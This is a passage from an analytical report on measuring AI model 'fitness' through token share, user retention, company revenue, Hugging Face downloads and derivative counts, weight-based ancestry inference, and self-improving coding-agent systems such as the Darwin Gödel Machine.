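Counting tokens also gives long requests more weight. Suppose one model handles 100 programming requests of 20,000 tokens each, and another handles 1,000 chats of 2,000 tokens each. Their token shares are equal, but the second handles 91% of the requests. On OpenRouter, programming grew from about 11% of tokens in early 2025 to more than half by late in the year, so a model that people use for coding could have gained token share over that period without gaining any users.

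### Retention as survival

If each user counts as one individual in a model's population, retention, the share of users who stay, is the survival part of the model's absolute fitness. New users are the fertility part. The population's monthly growth factor is

growth factor = share of users kept + new users per existing user

Aubakirova and colleagues measured retention by grouping each model's users into cohorts by when they started and checking what share of each cohort was active in later months. Most cohorts shrank quickly, but the May 2025 cohort for Claude 4 Sonnet and the June 2025 cohort for Gemini 2.5 Pro each still had about 40% of their users after five months. Later cohorts of the same models had much lower retention.

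Retaining 40% of users after five months is equivalent to retaining 0.4^(1/5) = 83% each month. The model then needs new users equal to 17% of its existing ones every month to keep the same number of users. A model that retained 10% after five months would retain 63% a month and need 37% in new users. These are monthly averages, and losses are probably heavier in the first month, when people try a model and drop it.

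Aubakirova and colleagues explain the pattern with the Cinderella "glass slipper" effect. Some developers have a task that no existing model can do well enough or cheaply enough. When a new model can, they build their software around it and have little reason to switch when rivals catch up. Developers who arrive later can choose from several adequate models, so they are less attached to any one. GPT-4o Mini had one loyal cohort, from its launch in July 2024, and all later cohorts left quickly. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick had no loyal cohort, which they take to mean that neither model was the first to solve an important problem.

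This is plausible, but it has some of the circularity that troubled biologists. The study infers that a model fitted its users' work from the fact that they stayed, then uses the fit to explain why they stayed. Without the text of the prompts, it couldn't check whether the loyal users had a task that earlier models failed at. Early cohorts might instead contain more professional developers, who would stay longer with any model they adopted.

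Timing is another possible explanation. Claude 4.5 Sonnet began gaining share rapidly at the end of September 2025. By then, people who started using Claude 4 Sonnet in May had had four months to build things with it, while those who started in August had had only one or two. Comparing groups of users who started with different models in the same month, and had the same new alternatives, would help separate these effects.

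For some questions, switching to a successor shouldn't count as a loss. A customer who moves from Claude 4 Sonnet to Claude 4.5 Sonnet has stopped using the first model but stayed within its lineage, if the two models share one. Retention also ends when a developer withdraws a model, as OpenAI did for a time with GPT-4o.

Users who leave a model sometimes return. In some user cohorts for DeepSeek's models, retention fell and then rose again. Retention can rise this way because the study counts everyone active in a given month, including people who skipped earlier months. A researcher who measured retention only at its lowest point would therefore underestimate how many users the model would eventually keep.

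### Revenue share

Revenue is better documented than usage, because companies that sell shares to the public have to report it. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a prospectus in October 2026 before listing on the stock market in November. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports that the prospectus showed revenue of $16.3 billion for the first half of the year, 14 times the figure for the same period of 2025. Sacra's *Anthropic* lists third-quarter revenue of $16.96 billion.

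News reports more often quote a run rate, which is revenue from a recent period scaled up to a full year. A company that earned $5 billion last month has a run rate of $60 billion, whatever it earned before that. Anthropic's run rate was about $81 billion at the end of October, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026).

Two recent estimates of OpenAI's run rate conflict. *OpenAI's Run Rate Is Flat at $50 Billion, WSJ Reports* (Pritchard, 2026) gives $50 billion at the end of November, while *AI* (Parekh, 2026), a newsletter post from a few days earlier, gives about $70 billion. Anthropic's share of the two companies' combined run rate would be 62% with the first figure and 54% with the second. The lower figure looks more likely. *An update on AI’s most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts OpenAI's run rate at just over $40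 billion in August, after it had taken a year to triple. To reach $70 billion by late November, OpenAI would have had to grow by up to three-quarters in three months.

The companies also record revenue differently. According to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*, when a customer buys Claude through a cloud provider such as Amazon, Anthropic records the whole payment as revenue and the provider's cut as a cost. If a customer paid $100 and the provider kept $20, Anthropic would report $100, while a company that recorded only what it received would report $80. The two companies' revenue shares would then differ even if their customers spent the same amount.

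A more basic difficulty is that these revenue figures cover companies and products, while fitness is supposed to be a property of models. Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* reports that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, passed a run rate of $2.5 billion in February 2026. But a product can switch to a new model without its customers doing anything. Google's accounts are even less helpful, because Google Cloud sells storage and computing as well as Gemini.

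One figure from the prospectus comes closer to describing models because it separates revenue by model age. *Anthropic's S-1 in seven charts* (Azhar, 2026) reports that more than 80% of Anthropic's current revenue came from models no more than six months old. The company's revenue can therefore grow quickly while revenue from most of its models falls. A researcher who used the company's growth to measure the fitness of any one Claude model would record a rise for most of that model's life, when its revenue was falling.

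### Why tokens and revenue diverge

Suppose one model processes 10 trillion tokens at $0.30 per million and another processes 1 trillion at $10 per million. The first earns $3 million and the second earns $10 million, so the first has 91% of the combined tokens but 23% of the combined revenue.

For example, in OpenRouter's data, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had about 1.5 times as much usage as Gemini 2.0 Flash, but cost $1.96 per million tokens compared with $0.15. If those were the only two models, Gemini would have had 39% of the tokens but under 5% of the spending.

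A model's prices and total token count aren't enough to determine its revenue. Neon costs $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. Its first 100 trillion tokens would have cost customers $300 million if they were all input and $1.5 billion if they were all output. If one token in sixteen were output, as on OpenRouter, the total would be $375 million. Google may have earned less, because developers often charge less for input that a model has already processed.

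Prices also change over time. Claude Opus 5.5 cut customers' cost per task by 40% compared with Opus 5, according to Rijo (2026), in *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says*. Customers would have to give it 67% more tasks for revenue to stay the same. If they gave it only 50% more, usage would rise but revenue would fall by 10%. Token counts could also mislead here, since a model may be cheaper per task because it uses fewer tokens.

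Across the models on OpenRouter, a 10% lower price was associated with only 0.5% to 0.7% more usage. Comparing different models hides much of the effect of price, because better models tend to cost more and people use them because they are better. Aubakirova and colleagues don't claim to have measured how usage changes when a developer cuts the price of one model, and they report some signs that very cheap models led people to use AI for many more tasks.

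### Whether revenue pays for offspring

Revenue counts as evidence of a model's fitness only if it leads to more running copies of the model or to successors that inherit something from it. It is like the food an animal eats, which can support offspring but might also go to waste or feed another animal's young.

There is decent evidence that revenue now supports running copies. Tully reports that Anthropic earned $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 and spent $5.6 billion on computing power. Customers' payments more than covered the computing. At the start of 2025, Anthropic spent $2.51 on computing for every dollar it earned, according to an October post by Parekh (2026), also titled *AI*. Investors must have been paying for much of the computing then.

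The evidence about successors is mixed. By the end of June 2026, Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion from investors and still had $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments, so it had spent only about $9.4 billion more than it took in from customers. Its revenue from 2023 to mid-2026 adds up to about $21.3 billion, which suggests that it had spent roughly $31 billion and that customers had covered about two-thirds of it. This estimate is rough because revenue and cash received aren't quite the same. It also doesn't reflect timing, since most of the revenue arrived in 2026, after investors had helped to pay for the models that generated it.

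OpenAI depended more heavily on investors in 2025, when its revenue of $13.07 billion covered 38% of its $34 billion in costs, according to figures quoted in Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. Google could keep training new versions of Gemini even if Gemini earned nothing, because Google has a large advertising business to protect. A comparison based on revenue alone would therefore underestimate Gemini's prospects.

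Still, revenue may matter more than it appears to from these sums, because investors consider it when deciding how much to put in. Anthropic raised $110.8 billion in the first half of 2026, about 28 times the cash its operations produced, while its revenue was growing faster than almost any other company's. If each dollar of revenue leads investors to add several more, the added investment could do more for a model's successors than the revenue itself. But investors were also betting on future models, and we can't tell from the accounts how much they invested for each reason.

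To show that a model's earnings fund its own successors, a researcher would need to know how much more customers paid for the model than it cost to run. The researcher would also need to trace that money to a later model that inherited the first model's weights, data or training recipe. If a company spent a chatbot's profits on an unrelated robotics model, the profits would benefit the company without funding the chatbot's lineage.

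Even that wouldn't show that the earnings made a difference, since the company might have trained the successor anyway. A change in revenue unrelated to the model's quality would provide better evidence. For instance, a new tax might cut one model's sales by a third without affecting the company's other models. If the taxed model's successor then got a smaller training budget than planned, and the other models' successors didn't, the earnings probably mattered. The same pattern across several companies would be fairly convincing.

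Anthropic's slowdown in the third quarter of 2026 is a weaker test of the same kind. Quarterly revenue growth fell from 144% to 47%, which Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes partly to rivals' models improving relative to Anthropic's. In November the company still reported $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all of it for computing. It had presumably signed many of those contracts before growth slowed, so they don't show how it responded, but they make the hardware for future models depend partly on old revenue forecasts. Customers can leave at any time, as Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, but Tully reports that 70% of the $630 billion in computing contracts detailed in the prospectus can't be cancelled. If sales fell sharply, Anthropic would still have the chips for as long as it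 could pay for them, and the number of copies it ran might not fall for years.

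## Measuring downloads and derivative models

Nobody can count the running copies of a model with downloadable weights, but its download count and the number of later models listed as derived from it are public. Both numbers come mainly from Hugging Face and are easy to misread.

### How the counts arise

Hugging Face adds to a model's download count when its servers receive a request for the model's files. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026), a study of how widely people use open language models, defines a download as any such request over HTTP, the protocol that browsers and other software use to fetch files. The count doesn't show whether a person clicked a button or a program fetched the model automatically, or whether anyone then ran the model.

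Derivative counts on Hugging Face depend on a field called base_model, where the person uploading a model can name the model it came from. Someone who fine-tunes Alibaba's open model Qwen3-8B, for example, would enter that model's name. Hugging Face therefore records whatever parent the uploader enters, and a fine-tune has no recorded parent if the uploader leaves the field blank.

### What the ATOM Report counts

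Lambert and Brand tracked about 1,500 language models released since ChatGPT. They left out image generators and embedding models (which turn text into lists of numbers that a search engine can compare) because small specialised models can dominate download counts while having little influence on how the technology develops.

Hugging Face gave the researchers monthly download histories for six leading developers from November 2023 to 10 July 2025. Since then, the researchers' own software has recorded the running total of downloads for every public model each day. The early data had large unexplained spikes, so they filtered it with a rule based on the interquartile range, the gap between the 25th and 75th percentiles. If those percentiles were 8,000 and 12,000 daily downloads for a model, the range would be 4,000, and the usual form of the rule, with their multiplier of 2.5, would flag any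 day above 12,000 + 2.5 × 4,000 = 22,000 downloads.

A filter like this catches a sudden burst of automated requests but not a program that makes 5,000 requests every day, because steady traffic becomes part of the normal range. The filtering also stops in July 2025. Downloads of Chinese models rose from 97 million in March 2025 to 1.15 billion in March 2026, and part of that rise may be automated traffic that the filter would have removed.

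They count a model as a derivative only if its base_model tag names one of the tracked models and it has more than five lifetime downloads. They exclude copies repackaged in formats such as GGUF and MLX, which make a model easier to run on a personal computer, so they treat a quantization in one of those formats as the same model. This affects many models. The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026) reports 28,531 GGUF conversions of Qwen models, of which the Qwen team published only 54.

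Lambert and Brand count 942 million cumulative downloads for Qwen by March 2026 and 476 million for Llama, Meta's family of open models. Qwen overtook Llama only in September 2025. Their report has two different totals for all the tracked models up to March 2026, "over 3 billion" and 2.04 billion. Filtering may explain the difference.

### Correcting for size and age

Small models get far more downloads than large ones. Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters (the numbers that make up a model's weights) account for about three-quarters of the downloads that Lambert and Brand tracked. Older models have also had more time to accumulate downloads. A raw total is therefore a poor measure of whether a large new model is doing well.

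Lambert and Brand's Relative Adoption Metric, or RAM, compares a model with others of similar size at the same age:

RAM = the model's downloads t days after release / the tenth-highest count in its size class t days after release

The score compares a model's download count with the tenth-highest count in its size class at the same age. There are seven size classes and seven ages, from 7 days to a year. The baseline is the tenth-highest count rather than the average because one very popular model can raise an average tenfold. A score above 1 means the model has more downloads than the tenth-place model in its class had at that age.

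For example, the small model Qwen3.5-4B had 2.4 million downloads 30 days after release. The mark for its class at that age was 500,000, so it scored 4.8. OpenAI's much larger open model, GPT-OSS 120B, had 2.7 million downloads at the same age, but it scored 13.1 because large models rarely get that many.

Scores can change a lot as a model ages. MiniMax M2.1 and Kimi K2.5 are both large models from Chinese start-ups. A week after release, MiniMax M2.1 scored 4.16 and Kimi K2.5 scored 1.64. After 90 days, MiniMax M2.1 had fallen to 0.78 and Kimi K2.5 had risen to 9.55. A researcher who stopped measuring after a week would have picked the model that later scored lower, as with the two hypothetical models that swapped places in their eighth month.

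Lambert and Brand describe DeepSeek V3.2 as underperforming because it had only 648,000 downloads after 90 days and a score of 0.59. Yet their list of the most-downloaded models shows 16 million downloads by 23 May 2026, when V3.2 was apparently less than 180 days old. Another model's score implies that the 180-day mark for its class was about 1.1 million, so V3.2 had gone from well below the mark to about 15 times the mark. Many people may have adopted it late, or a few automated systems may have started downloading it repeatedly. The download count can't distinguish between these explanations, and the filter that might have helped doesn't cover 2026.

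RAM also doesn't fully correct for when a model was released. Total tracked downloads grew sixfold in the year to March 2026, so a model released in 2026 could beat the early totals of a 2024 model without being more attractive to users. Lambert and Brand reduce this problem by updating the comparison set every quarter, but this means scores from different quarters aren't comparable. GLM-5, from the Chinese company Z.ai, had 362,000 downloads after a week and scored 5.93 against the spring set. In September its successor, GLM-5.3, had 410,000 at about the same age but scored only 3.39 on Interconnects' *Artifacts Hub*, a site that publishes current RAM scores. If both belong to the largest size class, the one-week mark had roughly doubled, from 61,000 to 121,000.

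### Different measures pick different winners

Lambert and Brand also obtained monthly figures from OpenRouter for the ten open models that processed the most tokens. Combining these with downloads and derivatives gives three rankings of the same families in early 2026:

| Family | Cumulative downloads | Share of new derivatives, February 2026 | Share of tokens among OpenRouter's top ten open models, January 2026 |
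|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen (Alibaba) | 942 million by March | 69% | At most 14% |
| Llama (Meta) | 476 million by March | 11% | 0% |
| DeepSeek | 128 million by January | Under 10% | 31% |
| MiMo (Xiaomi) | Small | Under 10% | 27% |

Qwen's token share was at most 14.4%. Chinese models had 72.7% of the tokens, and DeepSeek and Xiaomi together had 58.3%, so Qwen shared the remainder with every other Chinese family.

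Llama's share of tokens fell from 37% in January 2025 to zero by August, but people kept making derivatives of Llama models. The zero partly reflects the data, which include only the top ten models, so a family whose use is spread over many models could be left out entirely. Even so, a fall from 37% is too large to be only an artefact of that cut-off. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash, released in December 2025, had 27% of the tokens by January 2026, without a comparable rise in downloads.

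The measures differ because they reflect the choices of different people. Most people who fine-tune a model need one that fits on modest hardware, and Qwen offers many small ones. The Qwen3 series alone has 66 models. Six of Qwen's small models had 32.9 million downloads in February 2026, about as many as everything from OpenAI, Mistral, Nvidia and three other developers combined. DeepSeek's best-known models have hundreds of billions of parameters. Few people can run a model that large, so users pay a hosting company to run it, and the company may need to download it only once. Developers probably still make derivatives of Llama partly out of habit, since they have software and training recipes that already work with it.

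Lambert and Brand say that all available usage data correlate strongly with downloads. This holds for countries, since Chinese models gained on American ones by every measure, but not for the ranking of model families. DeepSeek and Xiaomi were the families to examine for open-model use through OpenRouter in January 2026, while Qwen was the one to examine for the risk of a flaw spreading to later models.

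### Errors in the counts

**Automated downloads.** Many programmers use continuous integration, which reruns a set of tests whenever someone changes the code. If the tests need a language model and run on a fresh machine each time, each run may download the model again. If every run did, a team that ran its tests 200 times a day would add 6,000 downloads a month, even if nobody used the model for anything else. Programmers prefer small models for these tests because they load quickly. Lambert and Brand suspect that small models with unusual architectures get extra downloads too, because a test can use one such model to represent all the models that share its architecture.

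The AI Wire reports that all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a small embedding model, was downloaded 1.55 billion times in seven months of 2026, or about 85 times a second. That is about three-quarters of the 2.045 billion downloads Hugging Face counted that year for the whole Qwen family. Much of the embedding model's total probably comes from software that loads it routinely, rather than from people choosing it.

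Coding agents now add to Hugging Face's traffic. Anthropic's Claude Code made 67.8% of agent requests in April, 6.4% in May and 44.4% in July. The number of programmers using Claude Code is very unlikely to have changed that much, so the swings may come from a few heavy users or a change in how agents identify themselves.

**Hidden deployments.** A company can download a model once, store it on its own servers and start 50,000 copies from that file, but Hugging Face would record only one download. Cloud providers also keep their own copies for customers. Download counts therefore understate this kind of use, while automated testing inflates them, and the two errors together can reverse a ranking. For example, a team whose test suite downloads the model 6,000 times would appear 6,000 times as important as the company running 50,000 copies.

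Hugging Face's figures don't cover downloads from other platforms, such as Alibaba's own repository, ModelScope. Alibaba announced in August 2026 that Qwen had passed 3 billion downloads. *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* (Rai, 2026) gives this as the total for the previous six months, while *Alibaba's Qwen becomes world's most downloaded open AI model* (CCPIT, 2026) gives it as a cumulative total across all platforms. A download rate based on the wrong interpretation could be very inaccurate.

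Derivative counts are easy to inflate because uploading a model takes almost no effort. Lambert and Brand attribute a spike in Qwen derivatives in June 2024 mostly to spam that got past the rule requiring more than five downloads. They also write that Qwen became the leading base model "as early as June 2024". That date is doubtful if spam produced the lead, particularly since Llama's share of new derivatives didn't peak until August.

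**Missing and indirect tags.** An uploader may forget to name a parent, or may leave it out because the parent's licence forbids the use. A tag can also name an intermediary instead of the original model. Constellation Research, quoting Hugging Face's August report, notes that the third-largest source of derivatives is Unsloth, a community account that publishes versions of other developers' models ready for fine-tuning. If someone fine-tunes Unsloth's version of a Qwen model and tags Unsloth, a count of direct children credits Unsloth. Following the tags back another step would credit Qwen.

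### How many derivatives Qwen has

Published counts of Qwen's derivatives in 2026 range from 113,000 to more than 300,000. The spring edition of Hugging Face's *State of Open Source on Hugging Face* (2026) gave more than 113,000 models in the Qwen family's own count, and more than 200,000 if every model that tags Qwen is included. Hugging Face's August report, *The State of Open Models, Summer 2026*, gave 151,448. TNW's *Qwen is the world’s most downloaded open model* compared that figure with Alibaba's claim of more than 300,000. By the end of November, the number on Hugging Face had passed 170,000, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face最新报告* (2026), a Chinese news report on the latest edition.

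The counts of 113,000, 151,448 and 170,000 look like one steadily growing count made under the same rule, if the March report used data from around the start of the year. In August, Hugging Face put the rate of new Qwen derivatives at 180 to 210 a day. At that rate, growing from 113,000 to 151,448 would take about six or seven months, and reaching 170,000 would take about three more.

Alibaba's figure may come from a looser counting rule. In March, counting every model that tagged Qwen raised the total from 113,000 to 200,000, a factor of about 1.8. If the same factor applied in August, the looser count would have been about 268,000, which isn't far from 300,000. Derivatives on ModelScope could account for the rest. This explanation is a guess because Alibaba's published claim doesn't include a counting rule.

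Alibaba says it has released more than 460 open models. Dividing by 460 gives the average number of offspring per parent:

| Count | Qwen derivatives | Derivatives per released model |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, March 2026, narrower rule | 113,000 | 246 |
| Hugging Face, March 2026, any Qwen tag | 200,000 | 435 |
| Hugging Face, August 2026 | 151,448 | 329 |
| Hugging Face, November 2026 | 170,000 | 370 |
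| Alibaba, August 2026 | 300,000 | 652 |

The division assumes that every derivative is a child of one of the 460 models. Any grandchildren in the count make the average too high, because their parents were derivatives. The division also assumes that Alibaba had released the same number of models on each date. Alibaba announced 460 in August, so the March averages are probably a little low and the November average may be too high.

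Even a correct average wouldn't describe a typical Qwen model. Suppose 20 of the 460 models had 90% of the 151,448 derivatives. Those 20 would have about 6,800 each and the other 440 about 34 each, so no model would be near the average of 329. The 460 models also vary widely in age, and one released in July has had little time to be fine-tuned by August.

A family's total number of derivatives has a similar weakness as a measure of fitness, because it is the number of parent models multiplied by the average number of derivatives per parent. Google had 82,506 derivatives in August, a little over half of Qwen's total. If Google had released half as many models as Alibaba, the average Google model would have had slightly more derivatives than the average Qwen model. A fair comparison would match individual models by size and release date, as RAM does for downloads, and then compare their derivative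 counts.

### How concentrated downloads are

A small share of models gets almost all the downloads. In March 2026 Hugging Face reported that the top 200 models, or 0.01% of the total, had 49.6% of all downloads. By August there were 2.96 million models, and the AI Wire reports that 1.5% of them, about 44,000, had 99.2% of the downloads.

In the two reports, the share of models with fewer than 200 lifetime downloads rises from about half in March to 85.6% in August. New models can't explain an increase that large. Hugging Face had at least 2 million models in March, so about a million had already passed 200 downloads, and lifetime totals don't fall. Even if every model added since then had fewer than 200 downloads, the share in August would have been about two-thirds. Hugging Face must have counted differently in the two reports, so the figures can't be read as a trend.

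The top of the download ranking changes slowly. None of the 25 most-downloaded models in August dated from 2026, and 13 dated from 2022. Only one of the 25 was also among the 25 most-liked models. Likes tend to come in the weeks after a release, while downloads build up for years as software keeps loading the same files. Models with fewer than a billion parameters had 83% of all-time downloads, and those with more than 100 billion had 1%.

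*Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki et al., 2025) tracks weekly downloads of 851,000 models from June 2020 to August 2025. Hugging Face's March report draws on the paper for its breakdown of downloads by type of developer. Companies' share of downloads fell from around 70% before 2022 to about 37% in 2025, while independent developers' share rose from 17% to 39%. Many of these developers quantize or adapt other people's models and publish the results.

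Downloads have spread out among uploaders while remaining concentrated in a few models. They may be even more concentrated among lineages, each made up of an original model and its descendants. If a hobbyist's quantization of a Qwen model gets a million downloads, they count toward the hobbyist's total in a ranking of uploaders, even though the weights came from Alibaba. To measure how often people download weights derived from Qwen as well as the originals, a researcher would have to add the downloads of Qwen's descendants to those of the original models.

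Longpre and colleagues measure concentration with two standard statistics from economics, the Gini coefficient and the Herfindahl–Hirschman index. The second is easy to calculate by squaring each competitor's share and adding up the squares:

H = s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + …

H is the chance that two randomly chosen downloads belong to the same competitor. Its inverse, 1/H, is the number of equal-sized competitors that would give the same H. With ten equal competitors, H = 10 × 0.1² = 0.1 and 1/H = 10.

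By this index, Lambert and Brand's shares are much more concentrated for derivatives than for tokens. Qwen and Llama alone give H = 0.69² + 0.11² = 0.49 for new derivatives in February 2026, and the smaller families add at most 0.02, so the total is equivalent to about two equal competitors. For OpenRouter's top-ten tokens in January, DeepSeek and Xiaomi give 0.17, and the rest could raise this to at most 0.27. That range is equivalent to between four and six equal competitors.

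Totals from different studies are hard to combine. Longpre and colleagues' dataset covers 2.2 billion downloads over five years, only about 40% more than the AI Wire reports for all-MiniLM-L6-v2 alone in seven months of 2026. Growth must explain some of this, but differences in counting probably do too. A later version of *Economies of Open Intelligence* cautions that downloads don't directly measure deployment, API calls or revenue.

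### Inferring ancestry from weights

When a model has no base_model tag, researchers can look for its parent by comparing its weights with those of other models. Developers set a new model's weights to random numbers before training. Two models that start from different random numbers end up with largely unrelated weights, even if they have the same design and training data. Fine-tuning usually changes each weight only a little, so a child's weights stay close to its parent's.

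A large model might contain a grid of 4,096 × 4,096 weights, or about 16.8 million numbers. Researchers can score the similarity of two such grids on a scale where 1 means identical in pattern and 0 means unrelated. Two unrelated sets of n random numbers typically score about 1/√n, which here is 1/4,096, or 0.00024. A score of 0.01 would be about 41 times the typical score for unrelated grids.

Unrelated models might resemble each other somewhat because real weights aren't purely random. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) accounts for this by comparing two models' real similarity with their similarity after many random shuffles of one model's internal units. These units have no natural order, and a developer could rearrange them, along with their connections, without changing the model's output. If two models were trained independently, the order of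 units in one shouldn't match the order in the other any better than a random shuffle would. The probability that such a pair would score higher than all of 99 shuffled ones is 1 in 100.

Zhu and colleagues tested all 210 pairs among 21 open models and correctly identified every pair that shared an origin. Someone who wanted to hide a model's parentage could shuffle its units before publishing it, so they built another test that matches units by how they respond to inputs. This test also identified which parts of Llama 3.1-8B Meta had used to make the smaller Llama 3.2-3B.

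Finding that two models are related doesn't show which is the parent, or whether they are siblings. In *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery*, Horwitz, Shul and Hoshen (2024) try to reconstruct whole family trees. They link models so that the total distance between the weights of linked models is as small as possible. They infer the direction of each link from the number of extreme weights, which tends to rise during a model's original training and fall during fine-tuning.

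Linking the closest models works well if fine-tunes of the same parent change in unrelated directions. If two such children are each a distance of 1 from their parent, they are √2, or about 1.41, from each other, so the shortest links correctly run through the parent. But if the children's changes have a correlation of r, the distance between them is √(2 − 2r), which is less than 1 once r exceeds 0.5. The method would then link one sibling to the other as if it were the parent. This error is plausible because Laufer and colleagues found that two fine-tunes are more alike in their descriptive text than either is like the parent, although weights may behave differently from text.

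Comparing weights also can't detect distillation. DeepSeek made DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B by training a Qwen model on text written by DeepSeek's R1 model. By May 2026 the distilled model had 24.7 million downloads, almost exactly as many as R1. Comparing weights would identify Qwen as its parent but would not reveal R1's contribution, which accounts for much of the model's appeal.

Researchers could estimate how many derivatives the tags miss without making the 4.5 trillion comparisons needed to test every pair among 3 million models. They could draw 500 untagged models at random and test each against likely parents that share its design. If they found parents for 60 of the 500, the estimated share would be 12%, with a margin of error of about 3 percentage points. Among a million untagged models, that would mean roughly 90,000 to 150,000 missing derivatives. The parents found would also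 show which families the tags undercount most.

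## Benchmark scores and automatic breeding of agents

The family trees on Hugging Face have gaps because uploaders enter the parent models themselves. Some programs now breed AI agents automatically and record the parent of every agent they produce, so researchers can count offspring exactly. Their developers usually use "fitness" to mean something other than the number of offspring.

### Fitness as a score

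In evolutionary computing, a program generates many candidate solutions to a problem, scores them, and makes altered copies of the better ones. Programmers call the formula that produces the score a fitness function. A separate rule determines how many offspring each candidate has, so even here a candidate's score isn't the same as its reproductive success. If candidates reproduce in proportion to their scores, one that scores 80 will have twice as many offspring on average as one that scores 40. If the program copies only the top tenth, the candidate that scored 80 might have ten offspring and the other none.

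In Avida, a program that biologists use to study evolution, digital organisms are short programs that copy themselves, with occasional errors, into a limited memory where new copies replace old ones. With equal processor time, an organism that needs 200 steps to copy itself leaves twice as many copies as one that needs 400, so fast copiers spread without any rule that favours them. Researchers often give extra processor time to organisms that perform logical operations, but an organism that performs them without copying itself still leaves no descendants.

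A fitness function is therefore a breeder's criterion, like speed in racehorses, while Avida's organisms have fitness in the biological sense.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites its own code whenever it can prove that the change will help. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) considered such proofs impossible in practice and replaced them with tests. Their system breeds coding agents. The agents' code evolves, including their tools and the steps they follow, but the language model inside them stays the same.

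The first agent had one tool for running commands and another for editing files. Each iteration then goes as follows:

1. The system picks a parent from an archive of all the working agents so far.
2. The parent looks through the logs of its own test runs and proposes a feature to add.
3. The parent edits a copy of its own code to add the feature, which produces a child.
4. The system tests the child on 10 coding tasks, and on more if it does well. A child that can still edit code joins the archive, even if it scores lower than its parent. The system discards the rest.

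An agent's chance of becoming a parent is proportional to a weight:

weight = 1 / (1 + e^(−10 × (score − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + number of working children)

A childless agent that scores 50% has a weight of 0.5, and a childless agent that scores 20% has a weight of 0.047, so the system picks the better one about ten times as often. But once the better agent has ten working children, its weight falls to 0.045, slightly below the weaker agent's. This penalty for having already reproduced keeps the search from concentrating on one line too early, but it also partly determines how many offspring an agent has.

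Zhang and colleagues ran the system for 80 iterations, producing one new agent in each. The best agent's score rose from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages. They also tested versions of the system with one part changed:

| Version | Best SWE-bench score | Best Polyglot score (50 tasks) | Children able to edit code (SWE-bench) |
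|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% | 51.3% |
| Highest scorer is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% | Not given |
| Original agent makes every modification | 39.0% | 28.0% | 32.5% |
| No archive, latest working agent is always the parent | 23.0% | 14.0% | 32.5% |

Always breeding from the highest scorer did worse than giving every agent a chance of being chosen as a parent. On SWE-bench, two of the best agent's ancestors scored below their parents, and a breeder who looked only at scores would probably have abandoned that line. Luck probably doesn't explain the whole difference between the two methods, at least on Polyglot, where three runs of the full system averaged 40.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points.

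About 41 of the 80 new agents on SWE-bench could edit code. With the original agent, that makes an archive of 42 agents with 41 working offspring, or just under one each. The average would be close to one however good the agents were, because each new working agent adds one offspring and one possible parent. Only the differences in offspring count between agents are informative, and they need adjusting for age, because an agent created in the last iteration has no offspring even if it is the best.

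### Judging agents by their descendants

Zhang and colleagues assumed that an agent that is better at coding will also be better at improving itself, since self-improvement is a coding task. Wang, Piękos and colleagues tested that assumption in *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (2026, first posted in October 2025). For each agent in a finished family tree, they compared the score the search had used to judge that agent with the best score among its descendants.

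An agent's own benchmark score correlated only weakly with how good its best descendant was. For the Darwin Gödel Machine, the correlation was 0.29 on SWE-bench and 0.38 on Polyglot. For a similar system called SICA, it was 0.44 on SWE-bench and 0.27 on Polyglot. Squaring these correlations shows that an agent's own score accounted for about 7% to 19% of the variation in how good its best descendant was.

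Wang and colleagues' alternative, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, judges an agent by its clade, which means the agent together with all its descendants:

clade score = tests passed by the whole clade / tests taken by the whole clade

Suppose agents A and B have three children each, and every agent takes the same 60 tests:

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Tests passed by the agent | 30 (50%) | 24 (40%) |
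| Tests passed by its children | 27, 24 and 21 | 30, 33 and 36 |
| Clade score | 102 / 240 = 42.5% | 123 / 240 = 51.3% |
| Weight in the Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.125 | 0.067 |

A scores higher than B, but A's children are all worse than A, while B's are all better than B. The Darwin Gödel Machine would still choose A as a parent nearly twice as often as B. The Huxley-Gödel Machine would usually choose B. It adds some randomness to the choice so that a clade with a few bad early results can recover, and it adds less for clades with more test results.

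The clade score's correlation with the best descendant's score was 0.78 on SWE-bench and 0.63 on Polyglot. To avoid circularity, Wang and colleagues excluded the agent itself and the branch containing its best descendant from the clade score. However, these correlations give more weight to agents with more test results. If every agent counts equally, the clade score's advantage on SWE-bench is much smaller, with a correlation of 0.51 compared with 0.41 for the Darwin Gödel Machine and 0.44 for SICA. The best descendant's score is also an imperfect target, because an agent with 30 descendants has more chances to produce an outstanding one than an agent with two.

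All three systems started from the same agent, which solved 40% of a 60-task set from SWE-bench. After 800 evaluations, the Huxley-Gödel Machine's best agent solved 56.7% (34 tasks) and the Darwin Gödel Machine's solved 53.3% (32 tasks), a difference small enough to be luck. SICA's best agent solved 50%, but SICA ran into repeated errors after 360 evaluations, so its result isn't a fair comparison. The Huxley-Gödel Machine used 517 processor-hours compared with the Darwin Gödel Machine's 1,231, which is a more impressive difference, though some of it came from more efficient test scheduling.

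A clade score is closer to biological fitness than an agent's own score because it covers more than one generation, as counting grandchildren does for the flies whose offspring were sterile. But it measures the quality of an agent's descendants rather than their number, which still depends on how often the search picks each agent.

### Breeding systems in 2026

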